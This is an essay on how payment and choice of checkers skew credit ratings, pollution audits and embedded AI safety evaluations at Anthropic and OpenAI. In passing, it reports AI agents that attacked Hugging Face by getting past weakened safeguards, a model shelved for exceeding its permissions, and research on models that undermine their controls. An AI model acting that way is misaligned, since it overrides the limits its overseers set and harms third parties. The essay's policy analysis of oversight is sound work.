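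Issuers gain most from shopping for ratings when honest raters disagree. If each agency erred only 5% of the time in each direction, an issuer that asked three would raise its chance of getting an inflated rating from 5% to only 14%. This may partly explain why ratings of new, complicated mortgage securities went wrong when those of ordinary corporate bonds did not.

Shopping also puts pressure on the raters, because a strict agency loses business and may raise its grades to win it back. Economists call this response catering. Shopping and catering both end in an inflated grade, so they are hard for outsiders to distinguish. A second or third rating doesn't prove that either has happened. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, consider whether issuers buy extra ratings instead to give investors more information or to satisfy regulations that depend on ratings.

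### Why competition seems to hurt ratings but help forecasts

Policymakers have often hoped that more competition would make rating agencies more careful. Fitch was long a distant third behind Moody's and Standard & Poor's, but over about a decade from the mid-1990s, its share of US corporate bond ratings rose from around 10% to roughly a third. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation to examine whether the two older agencies behaved differently where Fitch had become a serious competitor.

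The older agencies' grades rose as competition increased. They also matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and predicted default less accurately. If the companies had simply become safer, their grades should have risen without becoming less informative. An earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (2009), also found that share prices fell further after a downgrade, which suggests that a company now had to be in worse trouble before an agency would lower its grade.

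One explanation, based on the condition for honesty in a repeated game, is that competition reduces an agency's expected future profit, so the agency has less to lose if investors stop believing it. Competition also lets a dissatisfied issuer switch to another agency.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about the industries where it grew might have raised the grades. Becker and Milbourn considered whether issuers turned to Fitch because the older agencies were becoming stricter, but in that case Fitch's growth should have coincided with lower grades. They also found no link between Fitch's market share and an industry's profitability or demand for debt. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, still disputed the finding, arguing that Fitch's market share was not an independent cause.

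Results from other markets suggest that competition between raters can inflate ratings but doesn't always. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after Standard & Poor's entered a market where A.M. Best had a monopoly. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that grades from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

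Stock analysts became more biased when they lost a competitor. In *Competition and Bias* (2010), Hong and Kacperczyk studied 15 mergers of brokerage firms between 1984 and 2005. When two firms that both covered a company merged, they usually kept only one of the analysts. The company lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own prospects, so the mergers give better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies that many analysts cover with companies that few cover.

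Hong and Kacperczyk compared the 948 companies affected by the mergers with similar companies that the merging firms had not both covered. For a share priced at $100, the average forecast of yearly earnings was about $2.79 too high, and losing one analyst added about 13 cents to that error. The increase was 78 cents for companies with five or fewer analysts and 3 cents for those with more than 20, though the 3 cents could easily have been chance.

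The overall 13-cent increase in bias was only borderline significant, but bias rose in 12 of the 15 mergers. It also rose by 11 cents among analysts at firms that hadn't merged, and that result was clearer. The increase therefore can't be explained by merged firms keeping their more optimistic analyst. Analysts at other firms evidently became more optimistic when they had one fewer competitor.

Hong and Kacperczyk think a single independent analyst can keep the others honest. In October 2007, Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at Oppenheimer, argued that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. More than 20 analysts covered the bank, and others began to report the same bad news after she did. The more analysts cover a company, the more likely it is that one will be willing to publish bad news, and the more expensive it becomes to keep them all quiet. Optimism improved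 an analyst's chances of promotion more when fewer analysts covered the same companies, which supports this explanation.

The findings on ratings and forecasts are compatible because a new rating agency gives the issuer another firm to hire, while a new analyst gives investors another forecast from someone the company did not choose. The company can't stop an unwelcome analyst from publishing, and investors can see all the forecasts. In the BB bond example, averaging all three agencies' grades would reduce the typical error by about two-fifths, while letting the seller choose among them would inflate the published rating by half a grade.

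Becker and Milbourn suggest further differences, including who pays, analysts' personal reputations and how soon errors come to light, since a bond may take ten or twenty years to mature. Comparing only two professions can't show how much each difference matters. Even so, whether more checkers help depends partly on who chooses among them.

### Would it help if the users paid?

Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, when, as Becker and Milbourn note, cheap photocopying was spreading. An investor who had paid for a rating could copy it for others, which made it hard for the agency to sell it to them.

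The best defence of issuer payment is that it made ratings free to everyone, including small investors who would never have bought a subscription. Agencies consider a company's confidential information only if the company pays. A switch back to investor payment might therefore make ratings more independent, but available to fewer people and based on less evidence. Defenders of issuer payment also point to the agencies' concern for their reputation.

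The evidence still suggests that the payer influences the result. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) summarise Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. If the agencies merely used different methods, the difference should not have depended on the amount of business at stake.

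Griffin and Tang studied complex structured securities at a single rating agency, which issuers paid. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the difference predicted later downgrades. This suggests that an agency can limit the damage from its conflict of interest by separating the people who make judgements from the people who win clients, though the two teams may also have had different skills or information.

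Having investors pay for ratings creates its own conflict of interest. US insurance companies buy many corporate bonds and like those with high interest, which tend to be riskier. But regulators make insurers hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. Insurers would therefore like risky bonds to get good ratings, so they can earn the high interest without holding the extra capital.

Nima Fazeli tested whether an investor-paid rating agency gives its customers what they want. In *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, on Oxford Law Blogs, he describes how Egan-Jones, whose ratings count towards insurers' capital requirements, gave better grades to bonds with higher interest rates. This was true even relative to the grades that Moody's, which issuers pay, gave the same bonds. The effect was stronger when a better grade could move a bond into a category with a lower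 capital charge, which is harder to explain as a sincere belief that the market was exaggerating the bonds' risk.

Fazeli concludes that regulations that depend on ratings can inflate them, no matter who pays. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) discusses a 2007 memorandum in which Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since neither issuers nor bondholders welcome a low grade. McDaniel also argued that competition might penalise high-quality ratings. As head of a dominant agency, he had an interest in making that argument, but Becker and Milbourn's results support it.

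The same problems would arise if an AI developer's customers paid for evaluations of its models. A business that buys access to a model will pay to find out whether it works, but has less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. If a regulator or insurer required businesses to use only certified models, a business might prefer a lenient certificate to an accurate one. News of an important finding would also spread within hours, so the evaluator would struggle to sell it to a second customer.

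### What happened when factories lost control of their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator each year. The factory traditionally chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

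These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper one could cost around $800. Auditors and factories told the researchers that some reports were available for as little as $200. At these prices, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories in two industrial regions. They randomly selected about half and changed the arrangement for those factories in four ways:

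- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more, with fees ranging from about $700 to $1,050.

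The engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of the other factories, which still chose and paid their own auditors. The difference was clearest for particulates, tiny airborne particles from the factories' boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the engineers'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, because it attracts less suspicion than a very low one.

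Across all pollutants, the engineers found about 56 of every 100 readings within the limit, but auditors reported 85. The new arrangement cut this gap from 29 readings to about five. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still recorded too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories that hadn't chosen them. So the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

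Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones. The regulator fined or closed factories, and sometimes cut off their electricity, but reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so very dirty factories risked the most from an accurate report. Honest audits would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because factories far above it could cut their emissions a lot and still exceed it.

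Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. At factories outside the new arrangement, auditors also reported more accurately after engineers had recently checked their work at one of those factories. But neither comparison was randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An assigned auditor could take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor known for leniency could still attract clients if factories chose their own auditors.

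Auditors in the experiment had to send their reports to the regulator, so a factory couldn't simply suppress a bad one, but it could still fail to submit any audit. Around 30% of factories did so each year, under both the new arrangement and the old. Some had closed or were not really subject to the rule, but others may have chosen to risk a penalty rather than have a report filed.

### Who should choose an AI developer's evaluators?

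A developer can shop for a good result without hiring an evaluator. Suppose a leaderboard lets it privately enter ten versions of a model and publish only one score. If all ten are equally good and chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best is ordinary product development, and part of the gain is real. The leaderboard could remove the part due to chance by testing the chosen version again on new questions and publishing only the second score.

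An outside checker could also publish every score, much as ARC Prize did when it reported GPT-6 Astra's scores in both harnesses. OpenAI could still advertise the higher score, but it couldn't stop readers from finding the lower one.

Once a model is on sale, its outside testers resemble stock analysts, because anyone can buy access and publish what they find. Before release, testers need the developer's permission, which makes them more like rating agencies. Licensing more evaluators for developers to choose from would therefore resemble Fitch's entry into bond ratings, and might lower standards. Giving more evaluators access that a developer can't refuse would be more like adding stock analysts. This is an argument by analogy, but it fits both sets of results from finance.

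Some proposals would take the choice of assessor away from the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the spending levels cited in the paper, $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, comparable to what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and an assessor would have to stop working with a developer after a set period.

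A common fund would greatly weaken the link between one developer's payment and one assessor's verdict. An assessor who embarrassed a developer would still have work if the fund's managers stood by it. But the developers as a group would still be paying, and an unhappy company could threaten to leave if contributions were voluntary, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The Gujarat study provides no evidence on these risks, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

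Rotation seems to be the weakest part of the plan. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could work for one factory, and the auditors still filed false reports. If the company chooses each replacement, an auditor has as much reason to be lenient to win the next client as to keep the present one. Under the fund, rotation could still prevent assessors from becoming too friendly with a developer's staff, but the fund's control over selection would probably matter more.

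Random assignment is harder for AI than for factory emissions. Many firms could measure Gujarat's pollutants with standard equipment, but few groups can test whether a model would help a skilled biologist make a weapon. The fund could divide assessors by speciality and draw at random within each group, but if only two qualified, the developer could still make a fair guess at which one it would get. The developer could also hinder an unwelcome assessor with slow or incomplete access, so the fund would need rules about access as well as selection.

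Repeat checks could work well. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first team in advance which ones. This would expose carelessness and false reporting, but not a blind spot both teams share. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that could help with shared blind spots, in which whoever hires the checker secretly changes something and sees whether the checker reports it. For AI, whoever hires the assessors might plant a known fault in a copy of the model and base part of their pay on how often they find it.

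Planted faults supply the ground truth that most judgements about danger lack. An assessor who finds artificial faults may still miss real ones of a different kind, but the fund would at least have a record of each assessor's work without waiting for a disaster.

Even with these changes, developers could still shop for favorable assessments if they could keep the results private. A public register could list every outside assessment when it begins, including its subject and the date the report is due. The assessor could withhold details that would help an attacker. If a developer commissioned five assessments and published one, readers would still know that and could ask about the other four.

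### Could insurers replace paid verifiers?

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a checker should lose money when it is wrong. He is responding to recent bills and state laws that would have private verifiers certify AI developers. Since developers would usually choose and pay these verifiers, he expects the verifiers to compete by being lenient, as rating agencies did. A government could revoke the licences of verifiers that were too generous, but it would need enough expertise to judge their work, and it would be using private verifiers because it lacked that expertise.

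Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would inspect the developer, set a price for covering the harm its systems might cause, and make safety measures a condition of the policy. If the insurer underestimated the danger, it would pay the claims. The government would decide how much cover a developer needed and check that insurers could afford to pay, but wouldn't have to judge which models were safe.

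Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of electrical and other products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, which apparently remain reliable. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894 because they would have to pay if faulty electrical equipment burned down a building. He thinks the present arrangement works because buyers are usually the people a product might injure, so they want honest tests. A cyberattack by an AI system, by contrast, may harm a company that never bought the system.

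Under Weil's plan, the developer still chooses its insurer. Suppose the right premium for a developer is $100 million a year, and three honest insurers estimate it at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The developer will buy from the first, just as the seller of a bond publishes the highest of three grades. But unlike the bond's rater, this insurer will lose $20 million in an average year, and it will raise its price or leave the market if the claims arrive regularly. If they come once in 50 years, it could charge too little for decades without noticing. Insurers therefore have the strongest incentive to be accurate about frequent, moderate harms.

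Critics also doubt that insurers can set a price without a history of losses. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had such a history, and charged more where they were uncertain. To price AI risk, they could use a model's test results, the computing power used to train it and how the developer deploys it. A developer that made its systems easier to inspect would then pay less. Policies would usually last a year, and a major new training run would lead the insurer to reassess the risk.

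Weil himself admits a weakness involving extreme losses. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a developer's systems cause $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its average loss is at most $10 million a year, a hundredth of the total. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $500 million in an average year, but would save the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard cost $20 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

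Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in such risks than a paid auditor does. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers the premium doesn't cover. He also suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. That would put more money behind each claim and give every developer a reason to care how careful its competitors were. Courts could also award extra damages after a near miss, while the developer could still pay.

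He also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses reduce the risk of extreme ones. These precautions include protecting a model from theft, containing it during tests and monitoring what it does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's evaluation got past weakened safeguards, and containment failed. The same failures could contribute to something much worse. Insurers would have good reason to fix such problems.

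The overlap is smaller for other dangers. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might lead to no insurance claims until somebody succeeded. An insurer that looked only at past claims would consider that model safe, and its developer could truthfully report low premiums. For such dangers, Weil's plan depends on the disclosure rules and public oversight he would add to it, and the government would again need people who understand the models.

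## How independent are the evaluators now inside AI companies?

Insurers and governments could judge an AI developer's risks much better if someone they trusted could look inside the company. Until recently, developers usually brought in outside evaluators only after training a model and shortly before releasing it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began signing up embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

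Anthropic has agreements with METR, with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI chose the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The agreements differ in how much the evaluators can see and how freely they can publish.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require removals in narrow categories |
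| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Accenture at Anthropic | New models and their safeguards, with less access than METR | Anthropic gives it weaker rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved staff, for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence |
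| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of a model from one large training run | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | A report on released models only. OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information |

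The developer chose the evaluator in every case. METR and Transluce take no fee, while Anthropic pays Accenture. All the contracts are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's work can decline to renew, even if it had no right to block the report.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to its internal systems, NDTV reported in October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, the risks that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend.

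Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information only in narrowly defined categories, and UA.News gives as examples the three subjects that METR cannot see. METR may tell readers that it disagrees with a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval and object publicly to removals. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

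Anthropic has a good reason to check SecureBio's work before publication, because a detailed review of weapons tests could help someone make a weapon. But checking the work first also lets Anthropic withhold a review for being critical. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review, which gives SecureBio a reason not to upset the company.

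METR had to bargain for its terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about removals. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR has worked with the leading developers for years, so it could probably ask for more than a new evaluator could.

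Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its inspectors or decline to have them back. Bank inspectors also report to officials who can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

### What happened to "employee-like access"?

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November, and many safety researchers thought they fell far short of that promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an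 employee's. It can request more as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo will send six researchers to OpenAI to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

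Apollo believes a truly independent assessment needs all the data an employee could use, since a developer might try to hide something. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, says, for example, that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only the training data can show whether the developer trained it to pass that test. An evaluator who sees only the score could think the model is better behaved than it is.

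At OpenAI, METR will start with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, which pointed out the footnote, isn't a neutral observer, because its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

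Goodfire's work is closer to engineering than to auditing. It will monitor training runs and help find faults, and OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an audit.

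Lack of time limits what evaluators can do, even when they have good access. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material to review that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

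OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Starting small is reasonable when several outside teams are entering a company that must protect its models from theft. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

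Mowshowitz nevertheless suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary White House accord that it signed in September with five other companies, and did not mention Altman's promise. The assessment planned for 2027 should show whether Mowshowitz is right.

### What can staff tell an evaluator?

Employees often know about problems that don't appear in any document. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews help evaluators discover what they have missed. She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

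Apollo can interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved. It may suggest names, and OpenAI stresses that assessors can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so an employee can't use Apollo to report a problem without the company's knowledge.

The list of approved staff could hide a problem even if nobody intended it to. Suppose 100 people work on a model and five of them know that managers ignored a warning about its training. Apollo would have a 42% chance of interviewing at least one of the five if it picked ten people at random. But managers who picked ten people they considered knowledgeable and reliable might well leave out all five, because they would be less likely to choose someone who had complained about them.

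Under a further rule that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If one of the five does tell Apollo about the warning, Apollo can publish the story only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo finds the warning in records it is allowed to use. Otherwise, it can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

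The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an employee may be mistaken or may have seen only part of what happened. It also lets OpenAI keep a true story out of the report by refusing to confirm it and withholding the records. The refusal would then be the only sign of trouble, and readers couldn't tell whether it concerned a serious failure or office gossip. Knowing the number of refusals would help them a little. If OpenAI confirmed 19 of 20 statements, readers would have good reason to wonder about the last one, but if it refused to confirm any, they would learn almost nothing from a particular refusal.

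In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, which has added to the suspicion. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was going back on its promise to evaluators. When OpenAI announced the agreements, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

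Boise State Public Radio's report does not give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals or establish that they were related to the evaluators. In response to the wider charge, OpenAI says it will expand the assessments. Former employees may have a grievance against the company, but Korbak also knew firsthand how much access evaluators had received. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, some of OpenAI's remaining staff may now be more cautious about what they tell assessors.

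### How much can a developer remove?

On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its researchers had analysed internal data for about 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

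In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic could redact anything in METR's study. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR's only remedy was to tell readers how much access it had received, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on that material.

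Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks. He also said that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

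His argument about competitors is plausible, since a list of the methods that sped up Anthropic's research would help any rival. But it applies to nearly all the evidence that could settle how fast AI is improving itself. So even if Anthropic never removes anything to protect its image, readers must either trust METR's judgement on this subject or do without it.

METR still published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic. It compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Understatement is the error one would expect from a developer when a high figure could trigger safeguards. This is only one case, however, and the figure was changing quickly. In September,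 Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

The headline estimate is weaker evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism than METR's criticism of the risk report is. A large speed-up also appeals to investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. The criticism of the risk report had no such benefit for the company.

McCandlish said the study was separate from the embedded arrangement, which gives Anthropic much narrower grounds for removing material. It is not yet clear how much difference this will make, because "model architecture" could mean a few technical specifications or much of what explains why a model has improved. The first embedded report will show how Anthropic interprets the term.

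OpenAI's terms with Transluce let OpenAI read the report in advance and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of the organisation Transluce is assessing, and no outsider settles the dispute.

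Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce had tested GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved that model for exceeding its permissions, it could have warned the committee but couldn't have published its results. A developer may give an internal model more freedom than one it sells, so this restriction could cover some of the most important findings.

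METR's rights have varied between publications. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve it. Some years earlier, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had described its work for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots without formal access commitments. Its position has improved, but readers need to check the terms of each report.

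### Fees, access and friendships

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Accenture could therefore lose a contract by being too critical. It is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a damaging report could cast doubt on a product its own staff rely on. Using the product so heavily also gives Accenture a reason to find ordinary faults in it, but less reason to look for dangers to other people.

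In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. It deserves some credit for pointing out the weakness of its own arrangement, but a company prepared to spend at least $1 billion could help set up a pool, perhaps like the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's own criteria also require evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or receiving funding from it. Accenture's contract is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

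METR relies on donations and says on its website that it accepts no payment for assessing risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. Transluce also takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a place to work. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

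Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict, but an evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models can do little without access to them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on evaluators, said evaluators were telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but it describes the same pressure that paid checkers in finance faced, except that these evaluators fear losing access rather than fees.

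Some critics think personal ties are a further problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) raises the issue of social ties between METR and laboratory staff. There is also a financial link. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which appears to have received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who then jointly led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. METR has since become a separate organisation, and the grant to its former parent is not evidence that anyone has influenced its findings.

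The best evidence of METR's independence is its record of criticising Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) complained that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", which is 6% of the answers in a sample of 16. It recommended a larger sample and more detailed questions. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic could easily have left out the missing answer.

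These criticisms show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but people who share friends and professional assumptions may still overlook the same dangers, however honest they are. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as safety employees, and leave them full editorial control. This would partly address the problem, and would work best if the groups came from different backgrounds, but few people outside the field yet have the necessary skills.

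### What does the law require?

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI evaluators. One establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A registry could help people find out who the evaluators are, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one listed.

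*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would prevent a company from describing a six-week pilot and a permanent inspection in the same terms. No arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI yet qualifies for the highest level, because the evaluators still depend on the developer for much of what they see.

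Illinois plans to require audits from 2028, and Connecticut is planning a pilot. In Congress, the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote. The White House accord commits its signatories to independent assessments, but it is voluntary.

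Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models only for show unless strong legal requirements prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations often do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law. Evaluators may then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. A law could easily fail to produce the kind of cooperation Anthropic showed when it encouraged staff to talk freely to METR.

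A law can give evaluators powers that no developer has granted voluntarily, such as a right to return after a critical report or to speak to staff without approval. It could also create an official body that reads the evidence a developer removes. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. A cleared government team could do this without revealing trade secrets to competitors. Congress could start without passing a law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks it should ask to see METR's full report.

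## What does the failure of top credit ratings say about claims that a catastrophe is unlikely?

Even an evaluator with complete access to an AI developer would have no record of past AI catastrophes to check the developer's estimate of their likelihood against. The developer has to build that estimate from smaller facts, such as how often a safeguard fails in tests, and from assumptions about how those facts combine. Rating agencies did much the same with mortgage securities. They knew how often borrowers had defaulted and used models to estimate the chance that enough would default at once to cause losses on a AAA security. Errors that would barely have mattered for a single loan made those estimates badly wrong.

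### How risky loans became AAA securities

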